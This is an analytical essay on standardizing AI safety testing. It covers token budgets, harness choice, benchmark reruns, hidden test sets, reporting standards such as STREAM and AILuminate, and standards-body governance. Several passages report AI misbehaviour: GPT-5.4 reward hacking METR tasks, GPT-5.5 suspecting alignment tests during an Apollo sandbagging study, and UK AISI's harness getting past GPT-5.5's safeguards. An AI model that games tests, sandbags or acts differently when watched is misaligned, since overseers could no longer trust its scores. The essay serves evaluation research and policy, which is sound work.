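Extra tokens don't help on every test. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* describes a newer UK AISI study in which every model stopped improving on HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, within the standard token budget. More tokens helped most where a model could check its own work, for example by running code or trying an attack. The study also covered 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, and found that the time a human expert needs for a task predicts how many tokens an agent will use. A standards body could therefore set larger budgets for longer tasks instead of one limit for everything. But large budgets cost money, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has not settled whether a cheaper version of a test counts as good practice.

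Testers sometimes limit the tokens a model can use to keep a test usable. The evaluation group METR reports results as a time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a person would take. UK AISI makes similar estimates for hacking. Without a token limit, the models it tests would succeed too often for it to calculate a reliable horizon, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. METR found that the horizon for software work had doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that pace, a two-hour horizon would reach sixteen hours in just over a year. A list of required tests could soon include several that every new model completes, and these would no longer distinguish between models.

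Even a new version of the same model can change the result. UK AISI first reported that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could not complete the industrial range. The model got stuck on the range's ordinary computer systems, so the failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. UK AISI then tested a later version, which completed the industrial range in 3 of 10 attempts and the corporate range in 6 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed the corporate range in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between the two models on the corporate range could easily be luck.

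### Why one harness can't answer every question

Test results depend on the harness as well as the budget. OpenAI warns that a standardized harness can understate a model's ability. It bases this on its own cyber ranges, where GPT-5.5 did better with compaction, a way for the harness to preserve the information a model needs during a long task.

Different models do best with different harnesses, so a standards body can't solve this by choosing the best one. Batzner and colleagues compared two harnesses on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Claude Code was cheaper than CORE-Agent with both Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, but it substantially raised accuracy with one model and lowered it with the other. On CocoaBench, another agent test, GPT-5.4 was equally accurate in the Codex and OpenClaw harnesses, but Codex cost less and was faster on average.

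A fixed harness is still the right choice for comparing models. METR uses the same tasks, scoring and small set of harnesses for all the models in a batch of estimates. When it added tasks and switched testing software, it announced the change and retested models. Readers can therefore be fairly confident that a difference in scores comes from the models.

The trouble starts when somebody uses the same number to judge danger. Suppose two developers run the capture-the-flag test, and the pass mark is the 20% limit from the earlier example. These scores are invented:

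| | Standard harness | Best harness for that model |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 18% | 19% |
| Model B | 12% | 35% |

With the standard harness, both models pass and B looks safer. But a criminal who wanted to use B would look for the better harness, and with it B solves far more challenges than the limit allows. Requiring a single method could therefore make the comparison fair but the safety verdict badly misleading.

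The standard could call for two results, one from a shared harness and one from the tester's best effort. OpenAI already does something like this by asking outside evaluators to run its models at least once in Codex, its own coding agent, in addition to anything else they try. It also suggests Codex as a shared harness for comparing coding agents from different developers. Codex is open source, but competitors might reasonably object to being tested inside an OpenAI product. A vendor-neutral body would have to choose a harness that no developer had tuned to its own models, or use several.

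The best-effort result is harder to standardize because testers can always try another attack. When UK AISI's experts attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards, they used Codex to build a custom harness that applied the same trick throughout a conversation. The harness elicited prohibited hacking content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. A standard that prescribed the attack in advance would probably have missed this one. A standard could instead set the attackers' time and budget and require them to describe what they did.

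OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost of a success. If each attempt costs $200 and one in twenty works, an attacker should expect to spend $200 ÷ 0.05 = $4,000 per success. That may be cheap for a criminal gang, even though a 5% success rate sounds low.

### Cheating and awareness of being tested

A model can also earn a score without doing the task, which testers call reward hacking. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4's initial results in METR's tests would have given a time horizon of about 13 hours, but human reviewers found that the model had exploited shortcuts in some tasks. When METR counted only successes without reward hacking, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

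The tests were the same in both cases, but the result changed by a factor of two depending on which successes people accepted. The capture-the-flag clause drafted earlier has this weakness, since it would give full marks to a model that found the flag in a solution file left behind by accident. A better clause would require somebody to read the transcripts and report the score both with and without suspected cheating. Reviewers may disagree about borderline cases, since good hackers also find unexpected ways into computers.

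A model that recognises a test raises a more difficult problem. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately do badly, when given reasons to think that a high score might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. According to OpenAI, the model still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third test.

The model's reasoning makes that result less reassuring. In 52% of the samples where GPT-5.5 had a reason to sandbag, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested. Apollo found no such signs in the comparison samples. The scores alone can't show whether the model answered honestly because it always would or because it thought somebody was checking.

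METR could remove the suspect successes and recalculate, but nobody has a comparable correction for a model's awareness that it is being tested. The International Network's guide warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and describes measuring this hidden awareness as an open line of research. A standard can require testers to report the signs they find, but it can't yet specify how much to adjust the score. Even reporting these signs depends on access to the model's reasoning, which METR and Apollo have only because OpenAI provides it.

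### When laboratories rerun the same benchmark

Testing agents is difficult, and older, simpler benchmarks also cause problems. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen benchmarks from Stanford's HELM. They converted both the official results and their own to the Every Eval Ever format, then compared the scores question by question.

The official and new runs of one benchmark, Entity-Matching, could not be compared because they had selected different questions. Both used the same HELM recipe, but a change in the data-processing software had altered the order of the rows. On another benchmark, the official records for Pythia, an open model, contained empty answers with scores of zero. The rerun produced real answers, which were mostly wrong but scored above zero. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores matched, and the remaining differences looked like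 ordinary random variation.

These faults had nothing to do with how intelligent or dangerous the models were. Someone who compared only the averages might never have found them, since an average that includes empty answers looks like any other low score. The common format helped the researchers find what was wrong with the tests, which is good evidence for adopting shared formats early. But it didn't always reveal the cause, because the original records left out some details of how the models had run.

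Batzner and colleagues give a second example where the model's behaviour is identical and only the arithmetic differs. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a piece of text, and lower is better. The tester adds up the model's prediction errors to get a total loss *L*, then calculates one of these:

- perplexity per token = e^(*L* ÷ number of tokens)
- perplexity per word = e^(*L* ÷ number of words)

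A text usually has more tokens than words, so the per-word figure is higher than the per-token figure. For Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, the per-token figure is 5.47 and the per-word figure is 8.79. For OPT-6.7B, they are 10.86 and 12.29. A reader who saw 5.47 for Llama-2-7B in one paper and 8.79 in another might think somebody had damaged the model.

Anyone who knows the token and word counts can convert perplexity per token to perplexity per word by raising it to the power of tokens divided by words. For Llama-2-7B that ratio is about 1.28, so a perplexity of 5.47 per token is roughly 8.8 per word. Nobody has to decide which formula is better as long as each report names the one it used.

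Most reports don't yet give this kind of detail. Averaged across the 31 reporting formats in the database, only 23% of records give the temperature setting, and the same share give the maximum length of an answer. The tester must have known these settings or could have looked them up, so a standard could improve reporting a good deal without any advance in the science.

### What the international network agreed

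Government testers have reached some agreement. Members of the international network met in San Diego in December 2025, when they also dropped "Safety Institutes" from its name and made Britain the coordinator, according to DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of consensus from the members' work. Evaluators should:

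- decide what a test is for before they run it
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work
- match the setup to the question, such as best-case or everyday performance
- check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts, even when money is short
- report each evaluation separately
- write the main findings so that non-specialists can follow them
- give the uncertainty and make the test resemble real use
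- consider other languages and cultures, where safeguards may work differently

NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* describes these as practices for automated evaluations, so they don't cover every kind of safety test. They are also quite general, and none would help a regulator decide whether a model was safe enough.

The members disagreed or were unsure about five questions: whether every evaluation needs a risk model (an account of how the thing it measures could cause real harm), what to do first with limited resources, how much to publish, how to test whole AI systems instead of models alone, and how flexible a report template should be. Even reporting could be hard to standardize, because testers can agree that a template would be useful and still disagree about which fields to require.

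By July 2026 several members had published their own answers. UK AISI describes a French paper that advises evaluators to work out which decision a test will inform, and which results would change it, before spending much money. A cheap first test can show whether a more thorough one is worthwhile. Singapore's institute recommends testing systems in realistic environments and grading them with a mix of fixed rules, language models and people. Canada's institute writes in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* that informed decisions and oversight require good reporting. The network has not adopted these proposals as common rules.

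People who favour early standards can point out that in seven months the members went from a list of principles to a guide detailed enough to cover how to divide a set of questions between tuning and testing. The developers' own Frontier Model Forum wants evaluation science, best practice and tools to advance "in parallel to longer-term standards", which would avoid waiting for the science to finish. METR's change of software also shows that a tester can settle on a method, replace it when it becomes inadequate and retest models so that the scores stay comparable.

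The critics can answer that METR can change its own method without anyone else's agreement, and that no law refers to the old version. They can also note that the network's guide doesn't cover the tests that matter most for dangerous models, including those for agents and safeguards. Agreement on how to run a multiple-choice test is progress, but it doesn't show that people will soon agree on how to measure a model's hacking ability.

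### UK AISI's plan to develop best practice first

UK AISI plans to start by working with developers and others on technical best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", and is not trying to impose requirements on developers. It set out this plan in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, after the British prime minister committed in September to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems.

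Its reason is that AI has improved faster than several of the practices for managing its risks, and that some risks now appear while a developer is still building a model. A standard that required tests only before release would miss those risks. A committee that fixed the list of tests two years earlier might well have made this mistake.

The plan roughly follows the order Bray recommended, with practice first and a written standard afterwards. UK AISI also treats its methods as provisional, and called the playbook its staff use for evaluations "a snapshot of how we evaluate frontier AI today, not a finished product". The obvious drawback is that developers can ignore best practice in the meantime. Atom's designers could wait because bloggers still had RSS, but a hospital at risk of cyberattack has no such fallback while testers work out how to measure a model's hacking skill.

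Abbate and Lekas suggested labeling recommendations as aspirational when they depend on future research, so that guidance can be published before the science is complete. Evaluators would then know which recommendations they could follow now, and regulators would know which ones they shouldn't enforce.

### Applying Bray's conditions to each layer

The lessons in *Atom as a Case Study* (Bray, 2006) come from a project that met all three of Bray's conditions for a formal standards process: plenty of earlier work, a fair idea of what succeeds and fails, and relations too bad for informal cooperation. The four layers of a testing standard meet these conditions to very different degrees.

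| Layer | Enough earlier work? | Do people know what works? | Has informal cooperation failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting format | Yes | Mostly | Partly, since formats remain incompatible |
| Test method for fixed questions | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Test method for agents and safeguards | Some | Not yet | No |
| Required set of tests | Some | Partly | Probably, where tests are costly |
| Pass mark | Little | No | Probably |

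A reporting format is the closest to being settled enough to standardize. Testers know from measurement that the model version, harness, budget and scoring method can change a result. In intertwingly's *No Inventions* (2003), Ruby wanted Atom's core to contain about seven elements that everybody could support, adding "Not guess, but know." Most items in the illustrative charter for an evaluation format would meet that criterion, but a measure of hidden test awareness belongs in an extension until somebody finds a reliable way to calculate it.

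A format can also cover the validity checks that OpenAI wants, without prescribing a method, by having evaluators report what they did and found. Cooperation has fallen short here mainly because people built their own formats, not because they quarrelled as the RSS developers did. Bray's third condition is therefore only partly met, and a modest project might be enough to write the first version. Bray expected Atom's earliest users to include people already hurt by the flaws in RSS. For a reporting format, the equivalent group would probably be the outside evaluators who have to reconstruct other people's tests.

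Methods for testing models on fixed questions are also fairly mature. A standard could specify the prompt, scoring rule and number of runs. The HELM reruns suggest a standard would also need to identify the exact questions, since a shared recipe wasn't enough. For agents, a standards body could standardize a comparison test if it said plainly that the score did not show the limit of what the model could do. It is too early to standardize one method for finding that limit or for attacking safeguards.

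Bray's conditions fit the required set of tests least well, because he was writing about a format, and delaying a format unnecessarily does little harm. A regulator could require developers to test for dangerous hacking skills while leaving the method open, much as the EU's AI Act calls for methods that reflect the state of the art. Doubts about the best harness are a good reason not to prescribe one, but the test should still be run. The rule would have to require a minimum effort and a full report, or a developer could comply with a budget too small to find anything.

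A pass mark is the part of safety testing least ready to standardize. China's refusal rates show that a standards body can set figures, but they measure how a service answers sampled questions, which is easier to observe than the most a model could do for a determined attacker. Testing a dangerous ability usually gives a lower bound. A model that solves 35% of the hacking challenges without cheating can do at least that well, but one that solves 12% might solve more with a better harness or a larger budget. A threshold could therefore be useful for requiring a developer to add safeguards or test further when a model exceeds it, but a score below the threshold would not be enough to declare the model safe.

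## Can safety tests be written in public?

Safety tests are harder to publish than the Atom standard was. The Atom group could publish everything it wrote, including the arguments in the IETF's public archives. The rules for a feed's title couldn't be used to cause harm, and a programmer who studied the test cases in advance would write better software. With a safety test, somebody may learn from the questions how to cause harm, and a developer that has seen the questions can improve its model's score without making the model safer. A full report may also reveal details the developer wants to keep confidential.

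### Why testers withhold material

A tester may need detailed questions and correct answers to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Publishing the answers would give the public instructions that experts had already checked. Tests of safeguards create a similar problem, because prompts that get past a model's refusals work for criminals too. Developers can't recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so a published attack on one may work indefinitely.

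Testers can reduce the danger by choosing their tasks carefully. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, is designed to measure abilities that could help an attacker "while minimizing information hazards". Some of the tests in *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a Meta coding model, use stand-ins for harmful biological agents, but Meta still kept those tests private.

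Publishing test questions also risks contamination, even when the questions are harmless. Developers train models on huge collections of web text, so a question published this year may be in next year's training data. ISED, the Canadian government department, points out that a developer can also use published questions to generate similar ones for practice. An agent with a web browser may look up the answers during the test.

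Suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of 100 questions unaided, but has already seen the answers to 25 of them. It gets those 25 right and solves 60% of the other 75, which is 45, so it scores 70%. Leaked questions make a model look more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous knowledge, but they can make it look safer than it is on a test of refusals, because it may have learned to refuse those particular requests while still answering similar ones. Overstating a model's safety is worse for the public than overstating its danger, and it also benefits the developer.

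Confidentiality is the weakest of the three reasons, though it has some merit. A complete report could describe an unreleased model, or explain a safeguard well enough for someone to defeat it. OpenAI's own list of what reports should disclose is "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". A developer could use that exception to hide something merely embarrassing.

### What secrecy costs

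Most frontier companies now run private biosecurity tests, according to *BioTIER* (2026), and outsiders have little way to tell whether the questions are any good. For example, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included no sample question from a 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan something (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, 2025).

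Tests often contain mistakes that a fresh reader might catch. OpenAI considers broken problems common enough that evaluators should routinely check for them, including wrong answer keys and missing files. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that a model may pass some tests on genetic sequences by using simple clues such as a sequence's length. A researcher who has the questions can remove the clue and see whether the score drops sharply.

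The Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory work, shows why outside checks can be useful. OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59%, the same as the earlier o1, on a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version in which they had to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, so the easier version had missed an improvement in a potentially dangerous skill. SecureBio could find this because it had the questions and access to both models, and because OpenAI had stated which version it used. The case is therefore better evidence for outside testing and clear reporting than for publishing every question.

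Publishing a result can be risky even if the questions stay private. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI let people with little training match or beat experts on some computer-based biology tasks, which might attract people who want to misuse AI. The researchers published anyway, arguing that concealing the finding would make it harder to develop safeguards in time. That seems right for a general result that gives an attacker no instructions.

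### Which parts of a standard can be public

The arguments for secrecy apply mainly to the questions and to some of the methods. They barely touch the rest of a standard.

| Part of the standard | Could it help someone do harm? | Could a leak spoil the test? | Could it expose a developer's secrets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting format | No | No | Only through what a developer enters in it |
| Test method | Yes, if it includes working attacks | Yes, if it reveals how to fool the grader | Sometimes |
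| Test questions | Yes, in areas such as biology and hacking | Yes | Rarely |
| List of required tests | Rarely | No | No |
| Pass mark | No | No | No |

An open working group could therefore write most of a standard on a public mailing list. The case for openness is strongest for the pass mark, because people who bear the risk should be able to see how much others have accepted on their behalf. Developers can aim for a known pass mark, but that does little harm if they can't see the questions.

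### AILuminate's practice and hidden prompts

MLCommons built AILuminate, a safety benchmark for general-purpose chatbots, in partnership with the AI Verify Foundation. Anyone could join the working group that designed it, but much of the test itself is secret. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe version 1.0, which sends a chatbot one prompt at a time and checks whether the answer is acceptable. The prompts cover twelve categories of hazard:

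- Physical hazards are violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
- Non-physical hazards are intellectual property, defamation, non-violent crimes, hate and privacy.
- Contextual hazards, which may be acceptable in some products, are sexual content and specialised advice on legal, medical, financial or electoral matters.

The English version has 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 official ones, with 1,000 per category in each set. Anyone can download a tenth of the practice set, and developers can ask for the rest, although MLCommons' website describes the whole practice set as public. The official prompts are secret, and MLCommons keeps others in reserve to replace them. It drew the practice and official prompts at random from the same pool, so someone who studies the practice prompts can learn roughly what the official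 ones are like.

However, MLCommons has to reveal its secret prompts to a developer when it tests a model through that developer's own online service. Ghosh and colleagues list this among the things that could make a benchmark unreliable. MLCommons forbids developers to tune their systems to the test and can ban offenders permanently, but only if it detects the tuning.

A group of language models grades the answers, and MLCommons keeps secret which models it uses and how it combines their grades. A developer with a copy of the grader could use it to block every answer from its chatbot that would lose marks. The chatbot would then get a perfect score while still giving harmful answers that the grader missed.

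The final grade depends mostly on comparison with a reference system. MLCommons takes the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters (a measure of a model's size) and uses the worse score of the two. If that reference gave unacceptable answers 2% of the time, the grades would work out like this:

| Grade | Unacceptable answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.1% or less, whatever the reference scores |
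| Very Good | Above 0.1%, up to 1% |
| Good | Between 1% and 3% |
| Fair | From 3% to just under 6% |
| Poor | 6% or more |

A chatbot's grade may fall if it doesn't improve along with small open models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several frontier models earned "Very Good" or "Good" in ordinary use, but every model tested did worse when testers tried to bypass its safeguards.

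### How often the grader is wrong

Ghosh and colleagues found that the grader was the largest source of error in AILuminate, and that this error was big enough for a system's margin of error to span more than one grade. They tuned the grader to miss as few unsafe answers as possible, which made it flag many safe ones. The reference system's score has the same bias, so comparing a system's score with it cancels some of the error. Their paper doesn't state the grader's error rates, but MLCommons has published error rates for the graders in its later jailbreak benchmarks, which measure how well safeguards withstand attack.

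| Benchmark | Unsafe answers graded safe (false-safe rate) | Safe answers graded unsafe (false-unsafe rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak v0.5 | 17.1% | 29.7% |
| Jailbreak v1.0 | 16.4% | 37.9% |

MLCommons warned that the v0.5 error rates were "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions". The newer grader misses slightly fewer unsafe answers but raises more false alarms, although MLCommons changed the grading rules between versions.

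The v1.0 figures come from *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026). They can't apply evenly across the benchmark. A grader that wrongly flagged 37.9% of all safe answers would call at least that share of answers unsafe, but the benchmark reports only 18.65% under attack. The human labels used to check the grader were also limited. Nine people labelled 40 answers and largely agreed on which were unsafe, then one person labelled the remaining 819.

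Publishing error rates while hiding the grader is a reasonable compromise, because readers learn how far to trust a score without learning how to cheat. Maple and colleagues also publish the scoring rules and each system's overall grade, but withhold the attack prompts and code. Authorised reviewers can see the evidence under controlled conditions. So far, these reviews have included one of the attack code by an MLCommons member, which is useful but less independent than an outside review.

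A researcher who finds a software flaw can usually report it privately and give the company time to fix it. A benchmark compares products in public, so attackers can also learn from a bad result which product to try. Maple and colleagues therefore report results on indiscriminate weapons only as a pooled figure across all the systems, and expect to keep doing so. Child-safety experts advised them that separate results for each system would help organisations that respond to child sexual exploitation. MLCommons expects to publish those separate results once it can give proper margins of error.

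### STREAM and statements from third parties

When a developer runs a private test, readers depend on its report. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Examples of what the report should disclose |
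|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The ability being tested, the kind of attacker, and a sample question |
| Construction and grading | The number of questions, who wrote the answer key, and how graders worked |
| Drawing out the model's ability | The model version, tools, prompts and active safeguards |
| Model performance | The scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs |
| Comparison | How human experts did, or why the developer made no such comparison |
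| Interpretation | The conclusion about risk, and what evidence would overturn it |

Under STREAM, a report gets one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. For example, it gets half a point for including a sample question and answer, and the full point if it also explains whether the sample is typical. Like any reporting format, STREAM doesn't measure the quality of the test itself.

McCaslin and colleagues let developers black out dangerous parts of a sample question. Their example hides the pathogen and the laboratory steps but shows what the question asks for, roughly how much text is missing and how hard the question is compared with the others. If a developer has to leave something out entirely, it should show the material to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include that party's statement in the report. It then loses no marks for the omission.

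Third-party review is a better way to handle confidentiality than letting developers decide what to hide. Readers must still trust the third party, so the statement should cover what the reviewers saw and whether they had any objections.

Reed and colleagues compared spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. None of the three reports included a sample question or fully described how testers drew out the model's best performance. The reports predate STREAM, so these gaps don't show that developers rejected it. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, though they invited the companies to challenge their findings.

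Some of the missing information was safe to publish. Google DeepMind's report showed only that Gemini did better than earlier Gemini models. It left out human experts' scores, which were already public for the tests it used. When Reed and colleagues added them, Gemini appeared to beat the experts on three of the six tests and to come close on the rest.

### The Canadian institute's principles

Canada's AI safety institute treats transparency as the default and lists three kinds of material that evaluators may need to withhold: dangerous data, findings from attacks on safeguards, and test sets that could leak into training data. Evaluators should still explain how they built and checked a hidden dataset, perhaps with invented examples. They should also disclose any conflict of interest. STREAM's examples include this disclosure for human graders, but it isn't a separate criterion.

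The institute would give different amounts of detail to three audiences. The public would get enough to understand the result. Trusted bodies, such as governments and independent overseers, could see more sensitive material under controls. Developers might need a full account of their own model's weaknesses to fix them.

To limit contamination, the institute would have an impartial third party keep part of each test set private. It thinks that part has to be large, but doesn't specify how large, or what researchers can do if they are refused access. An open standards body would need a procedure for appealing refusals, or its claim to openness would depend on whoever approved the requests.

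### What encryption standards can teach

Cryptographers faced a similar choice and mostly chose openness. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. NIST followed this principle with the Advanced Encryption Standard, a public method whose users keep only their keys secret. The agency invited designs in 1997, let cryptographers around the world attack fifteen candidates, and selected the Belgian design Rijndael in 2000.

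In a later NIST competition, for encryption that could withstand quantum computers, a public attack exposed a flaw that years of study had missed. The candidate SIKE advanced to the fourth round in July 2022. Within weeks, the mathematicians Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke one version in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST had not yet standardized SIKE, so the flaw did little damage.

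A testing standard can, like a cipher, combine a public method with a secret part. The reporting format and scoring rules would be public, like the cipher's method, and the questions would be secret, like its key. But questions are harder to replace than a key, which is a random number that a user can swap in a moment for another that works equally well. Experts may need months to write new biology questions, and if those are harder than the old ones, nobody can compare the scores directly. Theft could also do more harm, because stolen questions and answers might teach someone to make a weapon, while a stolen key exposes its owner's messages.

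The comparison with ciphers is weakest on outside checking. A cryptographer can test a cipher thoroughly with their own keys, without seeing anyone else's. Nobody can fully judge a hidden set of test questions by writing their own, because its quality depends on the questions themselves. Public attacks are also riskier for AI, because a working attack on a released model can cause harm the same day, while hardly anyone relies on a cipher that is still a candidate.

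### A biology test in three parts

Some biology benchmarks already publish only part of their material. *BioDisclose* (2026) sets out a plan to release its scoring scale, its analysis code and cleaned-up descriptions of 24 scenarios, while restricting the dangerous details. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) publishes two example evaluations and restricts access to the full set of 107.

Suppose a government institute has 400 questions about why virology experiments fail. It picks 100 at random for a restricted annex and seals the other 300.

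| Part | Contents | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Public record | The ability tested, how experts wrote and checked the questions, the scoring rules, the model version, tools and budget, experts' scores, the model's scores with margins of error, three invented sample questions, and a list of what is missing and why | Anyone |
| Restricted annex | The 100 questions and answers, the model's transcripts on them, any methods used to get past refusals, and the developer's confidential settings | Approved biosecurity specialists, partner governments' testers, an outside auditor and the developer's safety team |
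| Sealed test set | The 300 questions and answers, and the transcripts on them | The few institute staff who keep and run the test |

Before testing, the institute publishes a digital fingerprint of the sealed set, a short code that would change if anyone edited a question. An auditor can later use it to confirm that the institute didn't swap questions after seeing the scores. The institute also runs the model on its own computers, or gets the developer to agree not to record the prompts. Otherwise the first test could reveal the sealed questions to the developer.

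Suppose the model scores 71% on the annex and 58% on the sealed set. With sets of these sizes, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 11 points only about one time in twenty. The developer has probably trained the model on the annex questions or similar ones, so the sealed score is the better measure of its skill. Even if the institute had decided beforehand that a score below 60% would suggest the model lacked the skill, 58% would be inconclusive, because the margin of error is nearly six points either way.

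The annex also helps outsiders judge the quality of questions they can't see. If the specialists find that five of its 100 questions have wrong answers, the sealed set probably contains about fifteen more. The institute would have good reason to let an outside specialist read the sealed set, even though every extra reader makes a leak more likely.

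## Who would control the body, and could it keep up?

A standards body for AI safety testing would have to choose which specialists may read a sealed set of biology questions and decide when those questions no longer test new models well. A few companies could come to control these decisions, and the body may work too slowly to keep up with AI. The IETF offers the best evidence on both problems because researchers have spent years studying the drafts, emails and attendance records it publishes.

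### Who takes part in the IETF

In 2025, about 8,590 people posted to an IETF mailing list, attended a meeting or wrote a draft, according to an IETF snapshot. In the IETF's community survey, 41% of respondents were from Europe, 36% from North America, 11% from Asia, and about 3% each from Africa and Latin America. More than half worked in business, 22% in academia and 9% in civil society. These shares are rough because only about 3% of the addresses surveyed produced a reply.

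The people who write the IETF's standards have become more international. *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* shows that North America's share of RFC authors fell from 75% to 44% between 2001 and 2020, while Europe's rose from 17% to 40% and Asia's from 6% to 14%. Africa and South America each accounted for about 0.5%.

Over the same period, authorship became more concentrated by employer. The ten largest employers' share of authors rose from 25.6% to 35.4%, with Cisco at about 12%, Huawei at 7% and Google at 4%. *Internet Fragmentation, Political Structuring, and Organizational Concentration in Transnational Engineering Networks* (Weyrauch and Winzen) counted differently and found that six companies supplied over 35% of authors by 2018, up from about a quarter in the early 1990s. The trend may since have stopped. *Two decades of IETF affiliations* (Zhang, McQuistin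 and colleagues, 2025) followed 73,764 people from 6,940 organisations up to 2023 and found that the diversity of organisations grew at first, then levelled off or declined. Zhang and colleagues' slides describe inequality between organisations as very roughly stable.

Discussion is also concentrated, with the best-connected 10% of participants sending 60% of the emails, according to *An Empirical Analysis of the Internet Engineering Task Force with Computational Methods* (Perkins, 2024).

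None of these counts proves capture. Cisco's engineers may write text that suits everybody, and the studies record who wrote a document, not who won the arguments about it. But in the survey that the IETF (2026) published in July, the statement that people contribute as individuals and not for their employers scored lowest of all the statements about working groups, for the fourth year running. Some respondents complained of "corporate capture".

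The Atom chairs' repeated bans were probably not an isolated case, since others also complained about behaviour. For *Changing Minds and Machines*, Cath-Speth (2021) spent three years observing human rights advocates at the IETF and conducted 65 interviews. The thesis describes working practices that exclude people and affect how engineers receive human rights arguments. The same researcher, in slides for a meeting of network operators (Cath, 2021), blamed confusing "procedural openness with cultural accessibility". One woman told Cath, "I don't need this in my work environment too".

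Women made up 9.8% of regular participants in the 2025 survey, up from 5.4% a year earlier. In the IETF's 2024 survey, women were less likely than men to feel that others treated them equally or that they had a good chance to share their views, although they reported no difference in how working groups treated them. In AI testing, driving people away would harm the quality of the standard as well as its fairness, because a biosecurity specialist who leaves after a month of abuse takes knowledge that the remaining engineers may not have.

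### What open rules prevent, and what they can't

The IETF's rules do make capture harder. A company can't win by sending more people, because chairs are supposed to judge objections instead of counting supporters. It also can't appoint the leadership. *From TCP/IP to MCP (2026)*, a comparison of governance at the IETF and newer AI projects, explains that ten randomly selected participants choose most of the IETF's leaders. Volunteers can qualify by attending three of the last five meetings, and no more than two of the ten may have the same employer. Twenty qualified participants can petition for a recall committee, which can remove a leader by a three-quarters vote.

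The AAIF, the Linux Foundation project that hosts MCP, works very differently. Its eight platinum members, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, each appoint one person to the governing board and one to the technical committee. Gold members share one seat on the board, and silver and associate members have none. The charter caps platinum membership at eight, so no other company can buy a platinum membership while all eight are taken. For the first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the charter.

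*From TCP/IP to MCP* does not accuse anyone of abusing this power, and a small leadership may make fast, coherent decisions while a project is growing. Unhappy developers can also copy the open-source code and start a rival project, but that threat is weak once the largest companies have built products on the original. The threat of a rival testing standard would be weak too if regulators and insurers had already written the original into their rules.

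Membership fees may add to the concentration. *Who shapes Web standards? (2025)* measured how evenly representatives in W3C groups were distributed among member organisations, using the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation has the same number and approaches 1 if one organisation has them all. It was 0.68 in chartered groups and 0.44 in groups without a charter. The study suggests that fees favour large organisations and those keen to influence standards, though it did not test this directly.

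Free entry doesn't solve the problem either, because participating takes time. Regular IETF participants spend a median of six hours a week on its work, which adds up to nearly eight full working weeks a year. Google can pay an engineer to do this, but a university lecturer may have to do it in the evenings. One person with an unanswered objection can hold up a text, but this rule protects outsiders only if one of them has read the text, understood the flaw and stayed in the argument long enough to explain it.

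### Company influence on AI standards

The gap in how much time people can give is even wider in some AI committees. One of the fifty standards experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed said that large technology companies pay people generously to work 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than eighteen months to become comfortable with the process.

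Several interviewees said that large companies place experts on more than one national committee. This can get around the ISO/IEC rule of one vote per country. Suppose a company has offices in ten countries and an employee on each national AI committee. It has no vote of its own, but it can argue for the same message limit on all ten committees, and their delegations may then seem to have reached the same position independently. Delegations from poorer countries are often smaller and abstain more.

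This evidence is testimony. Nobody can repeat the IETF studies at ISO and IEC, which publish very little about who proposed or drafted a standard. Influence also varies by company. Interviewees said OpenAI had no tradition of formal standards work and was largely absent from it. The companies with the most influence over an ISO/IEC standard on frontier models may therefore not be those that build the most capable models.

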